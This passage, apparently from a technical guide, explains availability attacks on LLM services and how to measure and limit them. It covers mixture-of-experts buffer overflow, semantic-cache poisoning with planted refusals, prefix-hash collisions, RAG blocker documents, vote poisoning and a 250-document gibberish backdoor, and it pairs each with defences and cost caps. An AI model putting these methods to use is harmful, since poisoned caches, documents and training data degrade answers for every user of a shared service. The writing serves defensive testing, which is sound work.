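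When the relevant token's score s is 10, it gets 96% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, 18% in one of 100,000, and 2% in one of a million. But to keep half the attention, s only has to rise from 6.9 at 1,000 tokens to 13.8 at a million. Real models also have many heads and layers, so the formula explains how dilution could happen but doesn't predict when a given model will fail.

The same formula suggests that irrelevant text is more harmful when it resembles the relevant text. For example, nine outdated price lists might do more damage than a hundred pages on an unrelated subject. If the outdated lists score as well as the current one, the current one gets at most a tenth of the attention.

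Length alone didn't increase hallucinations in the patient cases. Omar and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each case with the same medical content, and models were slightly more likely to elaborate on the falsehood in the short version. But even the long versions were probably far shorter than the contexts that agents handle, and the added words didn't compete with the facts the model needed.

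The second way is for the application to remove important information before the model can read it. If an agent keeps only its latest 10,000 tokens, four average web pages of 2,500 tokens each are enough to push out the user's request, unless the software protects it. Compression can also lose the request, as may have happened in the strongest Clawdrain attack.

These two faults need different remedies, so a tester should distinguish them by recording the exact text that the application sends to the model. If the necessary fact is missing from that text, the application has to keep it. If the fact is there and the answer is still wrong, the tester should move the fact to the beginning, middle and end of the context in turn and check whether its position changes the answer.

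### When bad answers become an availability attack

Someone who confuses a chatbot in their own conversation may waste the operator's money, but they don't deny anyone else a usable answer, because the next customer starts with a clean context. This is true however often the method succeeds. Most of the experiments above therefore measure a weakness that an availability attack could use, but don't demonstrate an attack on other people.

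The attack harms a victim when the hostile text comes through a document, a tool result or an automated pipeline. Planted falsehoods suit this route best because they are ordinary prose that survives copying and summarising, and they don't depend on one model's weights. Klang warns that a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note "can slip through" and that a model can repeat it as if it were standard care.

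Nonsense strings are less suited to it. The attacker usually can't predict the text around the string, and software that splits documents or cleans up punctuation may break it. Long irrelevant text is easy to deliver in a large file or a wordy tool result. To apply pressure, an attacker normally has to take part in the victim's conversation, which might be possible in a group chat or by sending messages to an agent. The researcher who pressed the agent Ash until it refused to answer other people had that kind of access.

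Not every attack that reaches a victim is an availability attack. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injected text succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients. The attacks promoted particular substances, such as ginseng or opioids, or unsafe drugs in pregnancy, so they were attacks on integrity. Someone who fills a hospital's reference library with arbitrary inventions so that staff stop trusting the assistant is attacking availability, even if each wrong answer looks much the same. (Tampering with training data can also make a model write gibberish, and it affects everyone who uses that model.)

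### A paired test

To measure the damage, a tester needs questions with known answers and two versions of each question. The versions should differ only in the hostile element, since extra text or extra turns may change an answer on their own.

| Method | Hostile version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | The question plus a string found by searching on this model | The question plus random tokens of the same length |
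| Planted falsehood | A case with one invented detail | The same case with a real detail in its place |
| Pressure | A correct answer, then several contradictions | A correct answer, then the same number of neutral requests to check it |
| Long context | The question after irrelevant text | The question alone |

The pressure test also needs some conversations where the model starts out wrong and the user corrects it. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

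*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) separates the instructions from the question and makes either, both or neither hostile. The same design works for a product that combines a user's question with a retrieved document, and it shows which part causes the failure. For documents, the tester can also adapt the test in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, which gives models a genuine clinical guideline and an altered copy and asks which is more trustworthy. The tester should add a version with only the altered copy, because a real search may return nothing to compare it with.

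Each reply belongs in one of four groups:

- **Correct:** it answers the question, or explains that the premise is false where that is the right response.
- **Error:** it gives a wrong answer or treats an invention as real.
- **Abstention:** it declines to answer a question that has an answer.
- **Incoherence:** it is empty, unreadable, unrelated to the question, or cut off before an answer.

Combining errors, abstentions and incoherent replies would hide important differences, because users are less likely to notice errors. Counting only errors would make a model that refused everything appear safe. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) avoids this by testing both questions with false premises and answerable ones. The small on-device model it tested made up answers to 69% of the 110 questions with false premises, but refused only 0.7% of the 150 answerable ones. On factual questions, the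 model's confidence was close to 100% whether or not it was right, so a defence that looks for uncertainty would probably do little to protect it.

Automated graders make large tests practical, but people should check a sample of the grades. Sathyanathan and colleagues compared their grader with human judgements on 397 replies before relying on it.

The test needs many different questions. In Allaf and Ozcan's results, serious errors clustered strongly on particular questions, which tended to cause errors in several models. Repeating a few questions many times would therefore reveal little about how models answer the rest. They estimate that 100 questions gave them only a 56% chance of detecting the six-point difference they saw between two models, and that about 130 would have raised it to 80%.

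Like the tests of reply length, this one needs repeating after a model update. Liu, Cong and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than neighbouring versions but did worst at distinguishing correct answers from hallucinated ones.

### Calculating the loss in useful answers

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions in both versions and gets these invented results:

| Version | Correct | Error | Abstention | Incoherence |
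|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 170 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Hostile | 110 | 60 | 22 | 8 |

The share of useful answers falls from 85% to 55%, a loss of 30 percentage points. That is 60 fewer useful answers than the 170 from the clean version, a relative drop of 35%.

Because the questions are paired, the tester can also see which answers changed. Say that 64 went from correct to useless and 4 went the other way. With b = 64, c = 4 and n = 200, the loss and its standard error are:

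loss = (b − c)/n = 0.30

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √50/200 ≈ 0.035

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 23 to 37 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

If each reply costs 1.4 cents, like the ordinary question priced earlier, a useful answer costs 1.65 cents in the clean version and 2.55 cents in the hostile one. The operator pays the same total for fewer useful answers. Errors may do further harm. If each error cancels out the value of one correct answer, the total value falls by two-thirds, from 150 to 50.

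To estimate the effect on the whole service, the tester multiplies the loss on affected requests by the share of other people's requests that contain the hostile text. That share is zero if attackers can affect only their own conversations. Suppose the loss is 30 points. If the text is in a document that the product retrieves for 5% of requests, the service loses 1.5 points overall. If it is in a policy page retrieved for 80% of requests, the service loses 24 points, and users could reasonably consider it down.

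Defences need the same comparison because they can make ordinary answers worse. The title of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) refers to this problem, in which weak checking of the assumptions in questions lowers performance on general questions. Suppose a warning in the system prompt raises the number of correct answers to hostile requests from 110 to 140 but lowers the number for clean requests from 170 to 160. If a share h of requests is hostile, the warning produces more correct answers overall only when 30h > 10(1 − h), which is when more than a quarter of requests are hostile. Below that share, the warning could still be worthwhile if it mainly replaces errors with abstentions.

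## Keeping one user's input from spoiling other users' answers

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Answering a prompt doesn't change them, so the next user's request goes to exactly the same model. Aggressive prompting, such as threats, insults or floods of nonsense, therefore can't directly make the model worse for everyone, though people sometimes claim it does.

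One person's input can therefore spoil another's answer only through something they share.

| What users share | How one person's input reaches another's answer | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A batch | Tokens compete for places in the same expert | While the requests run together |
| Stored answers or calculations | The service reuses a result that an attacker caused | Until the entry expires |
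| A document store | The model reads a planted document | Until someone removes the document |
| The model's weights | Votes or web pages enter the training data | Until the provider replaces the model |
| Computing capacity | A busy service switches to a weaker model | Until the load falls |

### Requests in the same batch

A server processes many requests together but normally calculates each reply from that request's own tokens. A mixture-of-experts model can be an exception. Because an overloaded expert delays the rest, some developers cap the number of tokens each expert processes from a batch. Tokens above the cap skip that expert or go to a less suitable one, so one user's tokens can fill an expert's quota and displace another user's.

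Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, turned this into an attack. They set the cap with a standard formula:

cap = C × k × B × T / n

B is the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, k the number of experts each token uses, and n the number of experts. If C is 1, each expert has room for exactly an even share.

The researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, which has 8 experts (n) and sends each token to 2 of them (k). The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the attacker wrote the other seven prompts in the batch. Each prompt had 12 tokens, so an even share was 24 tokens per expert, and the researchers capped each expert at 38. A random search changed the attacker's tokens, and after 60 rounds they filled one expert and displaced the only victim token using it. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. Before the attack, the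 model gave 2 a probability of only 25.9%, compared with about 20% for 1, so a small disturbance was enough.

The attack failed when the cap was at least half the tokens in the batch, and when the victim's prompt came first. It also assumes that the attacker writes all the other prompts in the batch, puts the victim's last and can see the model's output probabilities. An ordinary customer of a busy service can't control the other prompts or their order, although some services reveal output probabilities. With continuous batching, other people's requests constantly join and leave the batch. Hayes and colleagues call their work a proof of concept in a toy setting and say it is unclear whether the attack threatens deployed models.

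Mixtral's standard code doesn't cap the number of tokens each expert handles, so the researchers had to add a cap. But providers have a reason to add one too, since it would limit the slowdown that repetitive prompts cause. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes setting such a cap while a model is in use and dropping the excess tokens, which would also create the condition that the buffer attack needs.

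An attacker might not need to control the whole batch. Suppose a model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If 256 requests are each writing one token, an expert receives 16 tokens on average, and a cap of 1.5 times the average limits it to 24. An attacker with 26 requests, about a tenth of the batch, could fill eight experts if all 26 tokens went to the same ones. The effect on other users' answers might still be small, because a token that misses one expert may still reach its other seven and continues to the next layer.

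An operator that runs its own mixture of experts should check whether its serving software sets a cap. Removing the cap stops the attack. An operator that needs a cap can raise it, shuffle the order of requests in each batch, or choose experts partly at random. Each change defeated the random search, though Hayes and colleagues don't claim that any would stop a better search.

### Answers stored for reuse

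Many people ask a service nearly the same question, so some operators store answers and reuse them. A semantic cache turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the embedding of a new question, E(q), with that of each stored question, E(k), and returns the stored answer if:

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The operator chooses the threshold τ, which is 0.8 by default in GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache. When the cache finds a match, the model doesn't run.

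An attacker with an ordinary account can send a rephrased version of a common question plus some text that makes the model answer badly. The cache stores the bad answer and, because the extra text only slightly changes the question's embedding, later gives it to people who ask the plain question.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, include refusals among the answers an attacker could plant. In their example, a user who asks for help planning a trip to the United States is told that the service can't provide information on that topic. Planting such a refusal is an availability attack, but it would reduce the operator's bill because a cached refusal costs almost nothing to serve.

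An attack counted as successful if the cache returned the attacker's chosen answer to the plain question. With default settings and 1,000 other questions in the cache, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on Amazon's AWS, 89% on Microsoft's Azure and 87% on Alibaba's cloud. In a separate test on GPTCache, attacks made without knowledge of the embedding model also spoiled the answers to 95.7% of rephrased versions of the target questions.

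Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* with a different method, which searches for a suffix that makes two unrelated questions match. The best version produced a false match for 81% of questions on AWS and 88% on Azure. When they tested agents that reuse stored tool results, the share of correct answers fell from 87% to 3%.

### How long a planted answer lasts

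If the cache already holds a good answer, the attacker's own question may match it, so the model never writes the bad one. The attacker then has to either wait for the good answer to expire or send enough other questions to push it out. Alibaba's cache entries last ten seconds by default, so an attacker would have to keep replanting the bad answer.

Suppose that when a stored answer expires, the next matching question determines its replacement. If honest users ask the question h times a minute and the attacker asks it a times a minute, both at random moments, the attacker determines a fraction a/(a + h) of the replacements. An attacker asking six times a minute would determine 75% of them for a question that others ask twice a minute, but only about 1% for one that others ask 600 times a minute. By this estimate, answers to popular questions are harder to spoil, although each success affects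 more people.

The threshold also matters, but the two available tests gave different results. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well until the threshold exceeded 0.95. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, found that success fell sharply above 0.75. They planted general requests to cancel a subscription, with a suffix added to each request, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues aimed each attack at one particular question. A stricter threshold may therefore stop only careless attacks, and it also prevents many legitimate matches.

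### Protecting an answer cache

Giving each user a separate cache stops the attack from reaching anyone else. It also loses most of the savings, because one person rarely asks the same thing twice. A business that serves several organisations can compromise by giving each organisation its own cache. Azure has a setting that divides a cache this way, and Microsoft's example stores answers separately for each subscription. But if all of an application's customers use one subscription, they still share a cache.

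Checking questions before storing them didn't work well, because the attacks looked like ordinary questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried looking for improbable text (average F1 score 0.37), rephrasing each question (0.53), and using classifiers trained to spot prompt injection (0.50). F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1.

Comparing the stored answer with the new question worked better. The team measured how improbable the answer was as a reply and got F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.92. The method suits factual questions, where a wrong answer is surprising. It might miss a planted refusal, since a polite refusal is a fairly natural reply to almost anything.

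Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, compare the questions instead. Their method deletes parts of the stored question to see whether the rest becomes more similar to the new one. If it does, the deleted part may be the attacker's addition. Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" cause the same change, so the method also looks for signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer, such as shared words. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries while rejecting 5% of legitimate matches, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per match. A false alarm does little harm because the model just answers the question again. But the method could miss text that provokes a refusal, since the two may share few words, so operators should test refusals separately.

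In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write the first few tokens of a new answer and reuse the stored answer only if those tokens also match. They report that this reduced successful attacks to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the cache's benefit. The method seems well suited to catching refusals, which rarely begin like a useful answer. An attacker could still plant a false answer that begins like the correct one.

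An operator can also choose not to store refusals, error messages, empty replies or replies that reached the length cap. Few of these are worth reusing, so the operator loses little by leaving them out. This helps even without an attack, because a single stored reply that fell into a loop could go to everyone who asks a similar question.

### Reused calculations

Prompt caching, described earlier as a way to reduce costs, reuses the model's intermediate results instead of its answers. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the results for that text are the same, so sharing them doesn't change anyone's reply. The danger is that the server might mistake one text for another.

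vLLM, the serving program used in several earlier experiments, divides text into blocks and identifies each by a hash, a short number calculated from the block and everything before it. Older versions used a fast hash that wasn't designed to resist attack. In about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of around $0.05, Wu, Ying and colleagues found a malicious block with the same hash as part of an application's system prompt. When the server reused the wrong results, the model behaved as if the malicious text were in the prompt. Every user who shared the cache could have been affected.

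The researchers demonstrated this on their own server running vLLM 0.6.4. They aimed to make a model recommend a malicious software package, but an attacker could use the same fault to insert text that makes every answer useless.

According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program has used the much stronger SHA-256 hash by default since version 0.11. Finding any two texts with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer. Operators with an older version should upgrade, and those with version 0.11 or later should check that nobody has selected a faster, weaker hash.

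vLLM can also mix a secret value, called a salt, into the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share results. Hosting companies don't necessarily do this automatically. Weights & Biases, for example, says that requests with identical openings may share a cache on its infrastructure unless the customer sets a salt. With a strong hash, sharing doesn't put the accuracy of answers at risk, though it can still let one customer work out from response times what others have asked.

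### Documents that block an answer

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a document store and give the results to the model along with the user's question. An attacker who can add to that store may plant a document that makes the model refuse to answer. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call these "blocker" documents. Each blocker targets one question. It must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and it must make the model reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe.

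An attacker may be able to plant a blocker, a document that makes the model refuse to answer, by editing a shared wiki, filing a support ticket or publishing a web page, depending on what the product searches. This doesn't require access to the model or to anyone's conversation. The blocker affects everyone whose question retrieves it until someone removes it. To users, the refusal looks like an ordinary gap in the product's knowledge.

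Zhang, Yao and colleagues consider cache poisoning more serious than planting a blocker because a cache returns its stored answer directly. A blocker has to influence the model, which may also read good documents about the same subject.

Cache attacks can be easier when a product uses both a document store and an answer cache. If the cache compares whole prompts, including the retrieved documents, two different questions that retrieve the same documents look more alike. In tests by Wu, Ying and colleagues, adding documents raised the average similarity from about 0.77 to 0.83, and the attacker needed 100 planted questions instead of 500 for a similar success rate. An operator can avoid this by comparing only the users' questions.

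Restricting who can add documents is the most direct protection against blockers. If the store has to include public text, the operator can investigate refusals by removing one retrieved document at a time and asking the model again. If the model answers once a document is removed, that document is probably the cause. With five retrieved documents, this takes five extra calls per refusal, so if 2% of requests end in a refusal, the number of calls rises by 10%. An attacker who plants two blockers for the same question would defeat this check, because one would always remain. The operator also has to limit the number of checks, or an attacker could run up the bill by causing refusals.

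### Votes that change the model

Some providers train later versions of their models on users' votes, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. A user's input can therefore affect the weights, but only after the provider runs another round of training.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary users could exploit this. Their simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one. The random choice matters because users can vote only for statements the model produces, and votes have little effect on a statement it always produces. GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement in 43% of trials, close to the ideal of 50%. The team tested only this step on GPT-5 and did all the training on open models with 7 billion parameters.

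In the main experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile and the rest were ordinary feedback. Some of the false statements described an invented animal called a "wag". The model chose the false description over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in each prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a provider that checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

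Adding more honest votes didn't weaken the effect much. With 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. A provider can make the attack harder by training on only a sample of its votes. If it uses 1% of them, an attacker would need about 10,000 votes to get 100 into the training data.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Those answers never contained the invented animal or the false news when the model was trained on up to 5,000 examples, even if 40% were hostile. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, 16% of answers contained the falsehood. The attack was also weaker with a different training method, direct preference optimization, for which Hillel and colleagues report false answers to 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open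 ones.

Insecure programming was an exception. After training with the usual 200 hostile examples, 60% of the model's programs contained a particular security flaw. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, voting for refusals, which most models already produce, might be an effective way for an attacker to make a model useless, but they didn't test this.

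The experiment shows that votes could change what everyone is told, but not that anyone has used them this way against a commercial service. Feedback may, however, have degraded a commercial service without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and later said that a new training signal based on users' votes may have contributed to the flattery.

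A provider can limit how many votes it uses from each account or group of related accounts, and discard votes on replies whose wording the user dictated. Before releasing a new version of the model, the provider can compare the written answers of the new and old versions, including how often each refuses.

### Gibberish planted in training data

An attacker can also influence a model's weights by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever its input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Each planted document began with ordinary text, then had the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

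They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 of these documents in the training data. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model. Perplexity is 50 when every token is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text.

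The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The models wrote normally without the trigger, so most users would never notice the backdoor. To cause an outage, the attacker has to get the trigger into other people's requests, for example by putting it on a web page that their agents read.

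An attacker might instead choose a phrase that people already use, such as the name of a popular product. The attacker would probably need to plant more documents, because the training data would also contain many normal pages with that phrase, which would train the model to continue it sensibly. Souly and colleagues didn't test such a phrase, so their figure of 250 documents may not apply to it.

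Developers train a model further before releasing it as an assistant, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and others, which found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of later training. But that study planted 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues didn't put their own models through realistic later training. In a related test, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It is still uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to affect a finished assistant.

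Developers can search training data for documents that suddenly turn into random text, which should be easier to find than plausible falsehoods. An operator that uses someone else's model usually can't do this, but it can keep a second model from a different developer available, since a trigger planted in one model's training data may not work on the other. This helps less if both developers collected the same web pages.

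### Weaker answers at busy times

A provider could respond to heavy demand by using a smaller model or allowing less reasoning. If it did, an attacker could make everyone's answers worse by flooding the service, without affecting the model itself.

In September 2025, after users complained about declining quality, Anthropic said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. It attributed the problem to three infrastructure faults, one of which had sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. That statement covers one company at one time, so an operator that depends on another provider should ask for that provider's policy in writing.

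An operator's own software may also switch models. In the earlier tests of LiteLLM, one customer could force another's requests onto a backup model. If the backup is weaker, the other customer gets worse answers. The operator should record which model wrote each reply and consider whether users would prefer a weaker answer or a longer wait.

A tester can check whether quality falls under load by sending the same questions at busy and quiet times and comparing the shares of useful answers, as in the paired test described earlier. The two sets of replies won't match word for word, even at temperature 0. A server's rounding errors can vary with the number of requests it processes together, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. Different answers at busy times are therefore evidence of a weaker model only if they are also worse on average.

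## Setting limits on replies, agents and spending

A limit on requests per minute doesn't limit cost, because it treats short and long requests alike. Ten requests a minute to Opus 5.5 cost about $202 a day if each is the ordinary 1.4-cent question priced earlier, and $94,464 a day if each is the most expensive request the model is likely to accept, at $6.56. With an agent, one user request can also start hundreds of model calls that the limit doesn't count.

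A billing alert doesn't cap spending, because it arrives after the money is spent. Suppose an attack costs $100 an hour. If billing data lags by six hours and nobody acts for two hours after the alert, the operator loses $800 beyond the alert threshold. To cap spending, the operator needs ordinary code that checks how much each call, run and account may use before the money is spent.

### Limits on a single model call

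A limit on input size stops people from sending enormous documents, which can cost up to $4.00 each to read on Opus 5.5. The limit should count tokens, not characters. On Haiku 5.5, a limit of 100,000 tokens also keeps every request at the lower of the model's two rates. An input limit doesn't stop short prompts that draw long replies, and it misses large tool results if the software checks only the user's message. It also blocks legitimate questions about long contracts or whole code repositories. TokenOps, Microsoft's open-source cost-control system for agents, handles an oversized tool result more gently by storing it and giving the agent a reference to it.

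An output cap stops runaway replies, including those stuck in a loop. Lowering the cap on Opus 5.5 from 128,000 tokens to 4,000 reduces the highest possible output cost of a reply from $2.56 to 8 cents. But an agent can still write many short replies, and a weak server may need an impractically low cap, like the 128 tokens in the ThinkTrap tests. As the cap is lowered, the first legitimate requests to be cut short are long drafts and hard mathematics problems. If a reasoning model reaches the cap before it begins its answer, the user gets nothing and the operator still pays for the reasoning.

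The output cap may not cover all the reasoning. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, warns that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap doesn't limit, and recommends also using the provider's separate reasoning controls. An operator can check for this by sending a hard problem with a low cap and comparing the cap with the number of output tokens billed.

### Limits on turns, retries, delegation and time

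A turn limit stops an agent after a set number of rounds. It can't cap spending on its own, because one turn may cost a fraction of a cent and another several dollars. Khan tested whether several frameworks' step and turn limits would keep spending under $0.0054 on a task that kept retrying. With the wordiest model, spending exceeded that amount by a factor of about 14.

Turn limits can also interrupt a lot of honest work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried a limit of five consecutive tool turns on 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them at the sixth turn. They then let agents continue past the limit unless their context was growing abnormally. This ended the interruptions, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. (They designed the new rule using the same 60 workflows, so it may do less well on others.)

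Retry limits stop a program from endlessly repeating a request that fails. Khan collected 110 public reports of missing or inadequate budget controls in agent software, of which 63 were confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports, although two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately. If each layer of a program has its own retry limit, the limits multiply, so a single limit for the whole run is safer, such as ten retries in total. A legitimate run that depends on an unreliable service may then use up its retries early and fail near the end.

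A limit on delegation depth restricts how long a chain of agents starting other agents can grow, but not how many agents each one can start. If each agent can start b others and delegation can go d levels deep, one request can involve 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents. With b = 5 and d = 3, that is 156. Reducing d to 2 lowers the total to 31, while keeping d at 3 and reducing b to 2 lowers it to 15. An operator should therefore also cap the total number of agents and calls. Broad research tasks will reach that cap first because they may use many agents in parallel.

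The security company Forcepoint simulated a related kind of growth, as SC Media reports. A research agent used a poisoned source that returned more "related topics" to investigate on every lookup. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, it made one call and spent $0.02. (A circuit breaker is code that automatically stops a run when it detects trouble, such as a rapidly growing number of subtasks.)

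The $10 figure in this vendor demonstration comes from multiplying two numbers Forcepoint chose, an arbitrary maximum of 500 calls and a price of $0.02 a call. Forcepoint also simulated the lookups and said it hadn't seen this attack in real use. A better test would also give the protected agent an honest source with many related topics, because an agent that stops after one call may be unable to do its research.

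A time limit stops tools that hang and loops that run slowly overnight, but an agent making many calls in parallel can spend a lot before the limit expires. Time limits are also most likely to cut off legitimate work during an attack, when an overloaded server slows every run. Users who then try again add to the load. The software has to cancel the model call when time runs out, or the provider may keep generating a reply that nobody will read. Khan notes that a cancelled reply may arrive without a record of the tokens it used, so a spending counter should use the worst-case figure until the provider confirms the real one.

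### What agent frameworks do by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK limits a run to 10 turns by default, according to Tessl's copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation. If a run exceeds its limit, the SDK raises an error, according to OpenAI's own documentation, and the developer has to decide what the user sees. Khan quotes a maintainer on handling this more gracefully: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

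LangGraph counts "supersteps" toward its limit. A superstep is a round in which every step that is ready runs, so ten steps that run in parallel count once. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, says in its documentation that complex programs may reach the default limit in normal use, and gives an example that raises it to 1,000. The developer nirgi reports in the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that the caller gets an error at the limit and loses the agent's partial work.

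Pydantic AI can limit total tokens, which is closer to limiting cost. But Khan describes a multi-agent example in the project's documentation that failed because it exceeded its token limit.

None of these limits is in dollars, and each counts something different, so a developer who moves a program to another framework has to work out new values. Ten turns may be enough to look up an order but too few for many coding tasks. A limit of 1,000 gives little protection from a large bill, since a 999-turn run in the earlier worked example cost $2,002 without caching.

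Developers can't count on the tools to have limits either. Zhang, Xia and colleagues looked for four kinds of safeguard in 3,830 public code repositories of MCP servers and related software, and found signs of at least one in only 71.

### A budget for the whole run

A spending cap on each run limits the combined cost of long replies, extra turns and growing context. The cap has to be outside the model's control, because hostile text can cause a model to continue. For this reason, Microsoft keeps models out of the part of TokenOps that enforces limits. The agent also shouldn't have its own credentials for calling a model, because a script it writes could use them to bypass the spending counter.

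The cap also has to cover the whole feedback path. Microsoft's engineers found a bug in their own test, which ran a research agent and a summarising agent as separate programs. Each program counted only its own spending, so a $2 cap on the run let each spend $2. The engineers fixed this by moving the count into one record that both programs read and update.

A shared record can still fail if several agents check it at the same moment. Each may find enough money for its own call, and together they overspend. In Khan's test, uncoordinated agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, but stayed within it in all 30 when a lock made them check one at a time. Khan also wrote a Rust library that rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice, but for a single agent, a four-line Python counter enforced the cap just as well.

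If the software adds up costs only after each call, the last call can push spending over the cap by nearly the call's full price. On Opus 5.5, a run with a $0.50 budget could overspend by $6.56. The software can avoid this by reserving the worst-case cost before each call and refunding the difference afterwards. Say a run with a $0.50 cap has spent $0.40, and its next call has 10,000 input tokens and an output cap of 16,000. The worst case is $0.04 + $0.32 = $0.36, so the software refuses the call. It could instead lower the output cap to 3,000 tokens, which fits the remaining $0.10 exactly. But if that cuts off structured data, the program may retry.

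Reserving the worst-case cost of each call also stops some runs that had enough budget to continue. With Khan's default method, the median reservation was 2.5 times the call's actual cost.

Stopping a run usually wastes the money already spent on it. TokenOps therefore tries to finish a run when it reaches about 80% of its budget, by switching to a cheaper model and telling the agent to answer from what it has. Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, its controls reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. Enforcing a cap naturally keeps more runs within it, and that share doesn't show whether the answers were right. An attacker who pushes runs past the 80% mark could make the answers worse without stopping the runs.

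### Choosing values from logged use

An operator can set each limit above what nearly all honest runs use. These invented figures describe a service with 8,000 runs a day:

| Use per run | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.04 | $0.11 | $0.22 | $0.45 | $1.90 |
| Turns | 6 | 14 | 25 | 48 | 130 |
| Minutes | 1 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 75 |

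A cost cap at the 99th percentile would stop about 80 legitimate runs a day, while a cap of $0.50 would stop fewer than eight. Someone should look at the most expensive runs before choosing a cap. If they all belong to one useful task, such as preparing an annual report, that task can have its own limit.

A small sample of runs can miss expensive ones. If the next run is drawn from the same mix as the n runs already logged, the chance that it costs more than all of them is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% after nine runs. The sample may also contain no long tasks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a cap of $0.10, four times the cost of the most expensive of their nine normal sessions. On 24 longer honest workflows, the same cap stopped nine before they finished, and only 13 succeeded.

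The researchers then let the cap rise to 13 cents and then 16 cents when software confirmed that a workflow had reached certain milestones. The agent's own reports of progress didn't raise the cap. With this change, 22 of the 24 workflows succeeded, and the average cost rose from 9.9 cents to 11.3 cents. The experiment didn't include a fixed 16-cent cap, so the extra money alone might explain the improvement. Checking progress should matter more during an attack, because runs that make no progress don't get the extra six cents.

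Existing limits can distort the logs, since a run that reached one might otherwise have used much more. If software automatically recalculates limits from recent traffic, an attacker can raise them by starting runs that use a lot of resources. A person should therefore approve increases, and no account should supply more than a small share of the data used to set the limits.

### Bounded Autonomy

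*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that combines run budgets with checks on progress. The system is meant for businesses such as customer-service platforms, where the operator controls the agent's software and knows what kinds of task it will perform.

The system's guarantees depend on four trust assumptions. Attackers may control the tool results, documents, database records and error messages that the agent reads, but not the host, the software that manages the run and its budget. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. The model's provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the output cap. The host can check results independently, for example by reading an order's status from the company's own database.

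The system works in four stages:

1. The host divides the task into fixed subtasks, each with its own permitted tools and a private test for completion. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. When the host has confirmed that a subtask is complete, it unlocks the ones that depend on it and replaces the old conversation with a short structured summary.
2. Each subtask receives a token budget once. Retrying, replanning or restarting doesn't renew it.
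3. Before each model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest permitted reply. It then charges for actual use and returns the rest. Separate limits cover time, the number of calls and the size of tool results.
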